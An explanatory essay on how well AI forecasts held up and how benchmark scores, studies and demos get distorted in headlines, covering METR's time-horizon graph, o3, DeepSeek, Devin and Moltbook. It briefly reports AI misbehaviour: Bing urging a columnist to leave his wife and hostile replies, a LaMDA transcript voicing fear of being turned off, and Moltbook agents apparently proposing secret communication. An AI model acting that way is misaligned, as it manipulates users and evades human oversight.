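The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Eric Schmidt, the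 former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy", which now seems overconfident.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how an AI company might automate its own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later, so progress could be somewhat slower than in the scenario without contradicting their forecasts.

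The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on a graph the group had published, which contained an error. The group's estimate of how much AI speeds up research also did badly. One of the group told a critic on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point.

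The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, but it used the less flattering method. It averaged the 15 predictions by category because seven of them were about computing power. Counting each prediction separately would have given a higher mean pace, 75%. When the group repeated the exercise in August 2026, the estimate rose to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may come from dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had included the SWE-bench miss. The group also acknowledged that China had not yet merged its AI projects, though the scenario had this happening by mid-2026, and that its biggest error was its forecast of AI's public salience.

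The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In their latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's finding that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

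This is a large change to make based on one report about one company, though the authors also considered other evidence. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3, AI contributed at most a 1.3-fold speed-up, and much of the five-month lead would probably disappear. The update also shows how hard it is to forecast even a few months ahead, since in August the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

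### What insiders predicted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists well-known public predictions and their outcomes. Some of the clearest misses come from lab leaders, and one comes from a senior researcher:

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then a researcher at Google, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | Graded as missed: the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% from 2014 to 2023 |
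| Elon Musk, head of xAI, May 2024 | "Next year", when asked how long until AGI | No AGI in 2025 |
| Sam Altman, for 2025 | AI agents join the workforce (AI Forecast Ledger's summary) | Graded as missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", in "three to six months" | Late, even at Anthropic |

Musk's answer, quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), was clearly wrong. The other forecasts are harder to judge. Hinton was predicting how well AI would perform. The number of working radiologists has since risen, which shows he was wrong to say people should stop training them, but it doesn't settle how well AI reads scans. General-purpose agents struggled to attract users in 2025, but the AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September.

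Amodei's prediction has had the closest scrutiny. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, a post from September 2025, estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20–25% of code in actual use. If Amodei meant all code, his forecast failed badly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, instead assumes that he meant Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to "many teams" and "not uniformly". Redwood Research estimated that, across the company, AI wrote around 50% of the code that staff merged into shared projects. It guessed that the prediction would come true after nine to 15 months, which fits Todd's rule of thumb.

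Redwood Research was more troubled by the claim of success than by the miss, because Amodei had not clearly corrected the claim and journalists had understandably repeated the first half. It also pointed out that people often misquote the rest of the forecast. Amodei said only that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" a year later, not that he expected it to.

Redwood Research suggests reading "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months. That gives the missed forecast a Brier score of 0.42 (0.65², where lower is better), about half of what either group in the 2022 tournament scored on the Olympiad question. These are single questions of very different kinds, and the 65% is Redwood's interpretation rather than the forecaster's own number. Still, a confident prediction that comes true a few months late is much easier to mock than a near-certain "no" to something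 that happens, but it is no worse an error.

Anthropic's most important forecast, that powerful AI will arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the company should be held to Amodei's full description, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", because its recommendations to the White House used similar language.

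### Benchmarks and the economy

The cautious forecasters have a good record on economic effects, which benchmark scores don't measure. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. An October item in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Epoch AI also points out that RE-Bench's tidy tasks and quick feedback are quite unlike real research on millions of lines of code.

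Revenue is the main evidence on the other side, since customers are paying far more for AI than most forecasters expected. But spending on AI doesn't show how much it adds to output, and insiders can overestimate revenue too. The same site reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

The cautious forecasts were also easier to get right, because a whole economy usually changes little over a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change at all did better than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Given this record, outsiders have good reason to take forecasts of rapid gains in AI capabilities more seriously, but much less reason to expect the economic effects to come as quickly.

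### Who chooses the forecasts

The choice of forecasts can decide how accurate forecasters look. AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. It was a prediction of Olympiad gold by 2025 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who doesn't work at a frontier lab. Loud predictions are likely to be extreme, so this method makes forecasters in general look less accurate than they are. Todd, who had been accused of buying into company hype, relied mainly on questions about benchmarks, time horizons and revenue. In his comparison, most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

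One remedy is to publish a full list in advance and grade every item. The State of AI Report, an annual review published by an investor, has done this for 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can't conclude much from the 48% hit rate unless they know how hard the predictions were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays and finds three on track, one wrong and four that nobody can settle yet. But "on track" is a judgement about the future, so an optimist and a pessimist could honestly give different grades.

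The better remedy is for everybody to answer the same questions with probabilities, as in the tournament and LEAP. Lab leaders mostly choose their own topics and dates, and seldom give odds. Todd's finding that they were only slightly too optimistic is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress.

### From two years to twenty

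These results don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give high or low estimates of risk.

This is not very surprising, because someone can do well for two years by extending a trend, whereas a forecast for 2045 depends on whether the trend continues and how far AI can speed up its own development. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

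## How does a benchmark score or a single study become a headline?

Most AI forecasts that can be graded so far concern benchmark scores, but few journalists or officials read a score at its source. By the time they see it, other people have designed a test, chosen which models to run, drawn a chart and posted it on social media. Something may be left out at each step, and the success rate, error bars, cost and type of task are easily lost.

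METR's time-horizon graph is the easiest example to follow, because METR publishes its data, its methods and many of its doubts.

### How METR makes its graph

METR introduced its time-horizon graph in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The graph plots each model's release date against its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight upward line means the time horizon is doubling at regular intervals.

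A METR (2026) analysis from March describes the test. It had about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anything from one second to about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no successful attempt to time, a researcher estimates the time instead. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

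*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours if β is 1 but about 70 minutes if β is 0.6. Two models with the same headline 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

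"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to the same page, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, contrary to a common belief. Nor does an eight-hour horizon mean that AI can do anybody's job. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would, and the tasks, unlike most work, are self-contained and have clear rules for success.

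Horizons also vary greatly by type of task. In a METR (2026) note, one of the graph's main authors wrote that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. By contrast, Epoch AI points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

### From the test to the headline

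Readers of the graph can't easily see which models are missing. METR publishes an estimate once a model is public and METR is willing to vouch for the number, but it has limited staff. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate.

Labs have more control over results that aren't public. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could say whether its findings depended on evidence the company had redacted. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, a caveat that is much harder to fit into a headline than "twice as fast".

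The chart itself encourages people to read too much into single points. In February 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had by far the longest horizon yet. The estimate depends heavily on how METR calculates it:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14.5 hours |
| After METR corrected a modelling mistake in March | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
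| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| 95% confidence interval | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The 9-hour figure gives the model a better record than it had, yet shortens its horizon. This happens because occasional failures at very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which stretches it out at the long end. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little to put an upper limit on its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that a single task more or less might have moved the result to eight or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

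METR's staff urged people on social media not to treat the number as definitive. But another METR researcher posted a message to old college friends predicting a world "many orders of magnitude more chaotic" than anything in their lifetimes. Sky News quoted that message near the top of its report, which Coast FM republished as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). Sky News also told readers that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. METR measures the length of software tasks, and its January note says that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate.

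Sky did go on to explain the 50% success rate and the wide interval, and quoted Becker as "increasingly nervous" about the measurements. But it then overcorrected by saying that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". Earlier models follow a rising trend, so uncertainty about one model does not make a slowdown as likely as a speed-up.

A noisy number can still be good evidence. In January, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. The exact number hardly mattered, because a model appeared to have covered half the distance by February.

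The graph has also reached policy documents. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the science for governments. The slope matters more to a policy memo than any single model. METR's January note also emphasises the trend, listing as its most important results the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection that AI would reach month-long tasks in 2030. But projecting further requires more assumptions, and a memo that gives only one date hides how much that date depends on them. The note points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model (how much harder each successive doubling is) moves the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

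### Is the trend sound?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph is beyond saving. For the 97 tasks in the middle of the original suite, METR used 286 successful human attempts, about three per task, by people it found mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with speed bonuses that most were unlikely to win. When METR compared such people with its engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. On the messier half of the tasks, which are more like real work, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time.

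These are good reasons to distrust any particular horizon, but they matter less for the trend. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the long tasks may be more inflated than the short ones, which would lengthen the doubling time. Suppose that whenever METR records one task as ten times as long as another, an expert would need only five times as long. A doubling time of four months would then become 5.7 months (4 ÷ log₁₀ 5), which is still very fast.

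ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times affect AI time horizons and their doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One likely error makes them too short. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, and taking them into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, a pattern that could change the doubling time.

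Equal distances on the graph don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The graph therefore probably overstates progress in 2023 and 2024, when the best models moved through that easier range, but this doesn't explain the gains since then.

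### The graph at the end of 2026

By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results from a new set of tests, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the rest of their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks, and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, the exponential trend continues where a computer can check the answer. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. (The models are improving at this too. A year earlier they were "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline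 above" it.)

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The full headline adds that AI "still fails the judgment test", so it keeps the qualification about the type of task. Neither the headline nor the article gives a success rate, but the article notes that most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates.

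Both articles also say that the original graph showed horizons doubling every four months. The original figure was about seven months, and the four-month figure describes more recent models. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year, while doubling every four months means growing eightfold. Here the mistake makes AI progress look less dramatic, because Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, and a reader would conclude that the pace had hardly changed.

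Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's graph with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. By Naam's estimates, the 80% horizon on this work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections based on the graph are 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. The gap matters to anyone who takes "a week's worth of work" to mean a week of office work. But Naam's ratios use projections from another index rather than METR's own measurements. Some of the tasks staff set may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% at any task length.

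### OpenAI's o3

METR doesn't sell models, but most launch charts come from companies that do. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy and earlier models had found very hard. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, published the test conditions the same day. On a cheaper setting, o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle. The setting that scored 87.5% used 172 times as much computing power, or about $3,400 a puzzle at the same rate, while a person would do one for about $5. OpenAI had also trained the model on the benchmark's public practice puzzles. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet."

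The version of o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model that used far less computing power, and it scored 53% at its medium setting. But cost was a poor reason to dismiss the December result, because high scores soon became cheaper. A year after that result, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% for less than $12 a puzzle.

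OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath. No other model had solved more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, revealed that OpenAI had paid for it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

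That lower score isn't evidence of cheating, because the model, the computing power and the set of problems had all changed. But outsiders couldn't repeat the December test, so they needed to know who had paid for the benchmark and who had seen the answers, and a headline with only the score left out both.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 many news stories said that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had matched the best American models for less than $6 million. The figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report said explicitly that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries. It was for V3, released in December, whereas the excitement was about R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek had built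 on top of V3.

The number became misleading when people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres and staff. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes the chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. That is a much fairer comparison, and it suggests that DeepSeek was several times cheaper rather than hundreds of times. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Quoting that as the "true" cost of the model overstates it, because the servers were also used for many other things.

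### Sceptical findings

Findings that make AI look weak are just as easily reported without their conditions. In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. Every model's accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The *Guardian* reported in its headline that advanced AI suffers "complete accuracy collapse" on complex problems.

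One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with 15. The models had to write out every move, and critics pointed out that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits. Some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, and the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one.

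The Apple paper partly answers this objection. Models often failed well before they ran out of space, and they reasoned less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed. Giving them the algorithm did not help much. So the study is decent evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out long procedures by hand, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason or that later models wouldn't improve. A well-known rebuttal by Alex Lawsen, which listed Claude as a co-author, also spread faster than its quality deserved. Lawsen later said it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

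Two months later *Fortune* reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Its source was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that itself develops technology for AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had looked into a custom-built or specialised tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production with a marked effect on productivity or profit.

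On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5 ÷ 20). The 95% includes those that never ran one. General tools such as ChatGPT did much better, with about 40% of organisations deploying them. The study also judged success partly by whether people in the company reported a lasting benefit within a fairly short period. It could still be right that most companies were getting little from AI, which would fit the weak economic effects so far. But the headline's number was wrong for pilots, and some of the blame lies with the report, whose own summary said that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

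Good Judgment's complaint about the LEAP summary also concerns findings that the publisher left out. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' 2024 score on the benchmark ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In its blog post, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group but left out a passage from the full report in which forecasters explained why an early AI win might mean little. They said, for example, that the benchmark has many questions on weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement, and that so many AI systems compete that one could eventually pass the mark by luck.

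Good Judgment is right that the reasons change the meaning. But the blog post did say that people disputed the significance of the achievement, and "bullish" is a fair description of an early date. Good Judgment also chose the more flattering way to present a number in its reply. It said that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets, scoring 0.40 to the AI's 0.59. Lower scores are better, so it could equally have said that the superforecasters' score was 32% lower.

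### Mathematics and proofs that outsiders can check

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers that use different terms for the same problem is useful, but that ability got little attention amid the mockery.

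Outsiders could confirm the results of 2026 much more easily. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In July, an AI-generated counterexample showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify.

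On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was 17 million lines long, far more than anybody could read. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By contrast, OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had still not been formally validated when Todd wrote about it in October.

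A proof checker would not have prevented the Erdős embarrassment, because the solutions were correct. Weil was wrong that they were new. Nobody needs to search the literature to know that the Riemann hypothesis was open, but somebody does for hundreds of lesser-known problems. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, Gebru and Bender argue that the mathematical results of summer 2026 were less novel than they looked. It is reasonable to ask that about a lesser-known problem, since a computer check can't show whether its solution is new.

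Checking seems to have made some journalists more willing to report a result as fact. In October the *Economist* wrote that OpenAI "claims to have solved" hundreds of problems, while the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026) ran the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But a few headlines can't establish a pattern, and Andreas Maier (December 2026) titled an article about another result *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, even though the proof was machine-checked.

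Lean can confirm the proof but not how Levent Alpöge and Claude divided the work, so it is harder to check who deserves the credit. The Understanding AI headline names a mathematician and no AI, whereas Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) titled a post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof also provides little evidence about how well AI does work that no computer can check. A writer who cites the Riemann hypothesis to claim that "AI can now do research" leaves out the type of task, as many readers of METR's graph do. On the same day Alpöge released the proof, METR published its finding that models could not yet design a useful evaluation.

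## What do demonstrations and withheld releases lead people to believe?

Most people have never read a benchmark table, but many have watched a clip of an AI model at work. A good demonstration shows that a system can do something, but viewers have to guess how often it succeeds. When a lab announces a model and then withholds it, outsiders have even less to go on, and many treat the decision to withhold it as evidence of what the model can do.

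### One success out of how many?

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and its makers record ten attempts and publish the best. The chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.107 ≈ 0.89

So about 89% of such sets contain a success to show. Other success rates give similar results:

| True success rate | Chance that a single attempt works | Chance that the best of ten works |
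|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | nearly 100% |

Viewers seldom know whether a demonstration was a single attempt announced in advance or the best of several. If it was a single announced attempt, a success favours a 90% success rate over a 20% one by 4.5 to 1. If it was the best of ten, a success favours the higher rate by only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

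The same arithmetic applies to failures. A system that succeeds 80% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so a critic who wants an embarrassing screenshot can nearly always get one.

A low success rate matters less when it is easy to tell which attempts succeeded. A programmer can test ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes, and a hacker needs only one attack to work. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose gets one answer and may have no way to check it.

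### GPT-3 and the *Guardian* essay

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected developers access to GPT-3, a text-generating model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2. By July their clips of the model had spread widely on social media. In one of the most popular, Sharif Shameem typed a description of a web page and GPT-3 wrote working code for it. The clips left out failed attempts, and most viewers couldn't try the model themselves. Sam Altman posted that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 "sometimes makes very silly mistakes".

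Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, asked GPT-3 how many eyes a foot has, and it answered two. But that failure depended on how Lacker had set up the test. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, showed that GPT-3 would reject many nonsense questions if the prompt first gave it a few examples of doing so.

In September the *Guardian* published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article". The editors explained in a note at the end that GPT-3 had produced eight essays and that they had combined the best parts, cutting some lines and rearranging others. The newspaper had also written the instructions, which asked for an argument that people have nothing to fear from AI. Readers who didn't reach the note would not have seen the headline corrected. Daniel Leufer, a digital rights researcher, said it would have been more interesting to see the eight originals. Without them, readers could not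 judge whether GPT-3 could sustain an argument for a whole essay.

### LaMDA, ChatGPT and Bing

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had better access to the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA than any of GPT-3's critics had to GPT-3, but this didn't help him judge it. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient, and published a transcript in which it described a fear of being turned off. He and a collaborator had assembled the transcript from nine conversations and edited some of their own questions. One question began by assuming that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient.

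Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found that the evidence didn't support it. Outsiders couldn't check this, but other conversations cast doubt on the transcript. When the *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it was a "dialog agent". Janelle Shane, who writes about AI's odd behaviour, interviewed GPT-3 as though it were a squirrel, and it answered as one. If such models tend to give the answers that the questions suggest, a transcript full of leading questions is very weak evidence of sentience.

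ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, let people choose their own questions and see every answer, including the bad ones. A million people signed up within five days. By 5 December the programmers' forum Stack Overflow had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many looked plausible but were wrong. Later that month, Altman wrote that ChatGPT was good enough at some things "to create a misleading impression of greatness".

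OpenAI had been offering developers closely related models for months before it released ChatGPT. Public interest in AI jumped even though the underlying capabilities had changed fairly little. The main difference was that ordinary people could now try them. But personal experience goes out of date. Somebody who tried ChatGPT in December 2022, caught it inventing a reference and never went back would have a poor idea of what later models can do.

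In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The *Times* printed the full transcript, so readers could see how he had steered the conversation, for example by bringing up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self". Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone.

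Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and it limited conversations to five turns. It added that only about 1% of chats ran to 50 messages or more, but that figure doesn't measure how often Bing misbehaved. People had also reported hostile replies to ordinary questions. When one person asked where to see the new *Avatar* film, Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and demanded an apology. Readers were wrong if they concluded that Bing usually behaved as it had with Roose, or that only a determined journalist could provoke it.

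### Gemini and Devin

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video. In it, Gemini seemed to watch a person drawing, doing magic tricks and playing rock, paper, scissors, and to comment aloud in real time. In the video's description, Google disclosed only that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. The next day, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported that Google had admitted its staff gave Gemini still images and typed prompts. A Google blog post published with the video included some of those prompts. For rock, paper, scissors, staff had shown Gemini three hand positions together and added a hint that it was a game.

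A clip chosen as the best of ten attempts shows something that happened, but Google's video showed an ability that Gemini didn't yet have. An executive defended it as an illustration of what developers might build. The video turned out to be a fairly good forecast. In May 2024 OpenAI gave a live demonstration of a model that could talk about what a phone's camera showed, and Google released a similar video that it said it had filmed in real time.

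In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One video appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the footage and found that Devin hadn't done what the client asked. Some of the bugs Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Brown finished the job in about 36 minutes, while timestamps in the video suggested Devin had worked for hours.

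Cognition had also reported that Devin solved only 13.86% of the SWE-bench software problems it attempted, though the best earlier system working without help had solved just 1.96%. Three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI got a similar result when they tried Devin for a month. It succeeded at three of their 20 tasks, failed at 14 and gave unclear results on the other three. A system that succeeds 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one success is enough to make a promotional video.

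Both the number and the video were evidence of real progress, and some people who enjoyed Brown's debunking drew the wrong lesson from it. By the end of 2025, the best score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up and somewhat easier version of the benchmark.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and listed 1.5 million agents within days. People shared screenshots of agents founding a religion, complaining about their owners and proposing to communicate in secret. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

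The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database exposed. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and the site couldn't check whether an AI had written a post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, looked into three of the most popular screenshots about secret communication. Two led back to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Karpathy later called the site "a dumpster fire" but still thought such large networks of capable agents were new and worth watching.

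The word "agent" probably made the screenshots more convincing. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call it "glosslighting" when people use a technical term for its everyday associations and can fall back on its narrow meaning if challenged. In everyday language an agent has intentions of its own, but the technical term may mean only a program that runs a language model in a loop with some tools. A reader with the everyday meaning in mind would see Moltbook as a society, while a programmer might see thousands of scripts whose owners had instructed them to post.

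### GPT-2

A company that withholds a model gives up revenue from selling it, which makes the decision more persuasive than a demo clip. But a company might also withhold a model because it is short of chips or because secrecy attracts attention, and a company that sincerely thinks its model is dangerous can be wrong.

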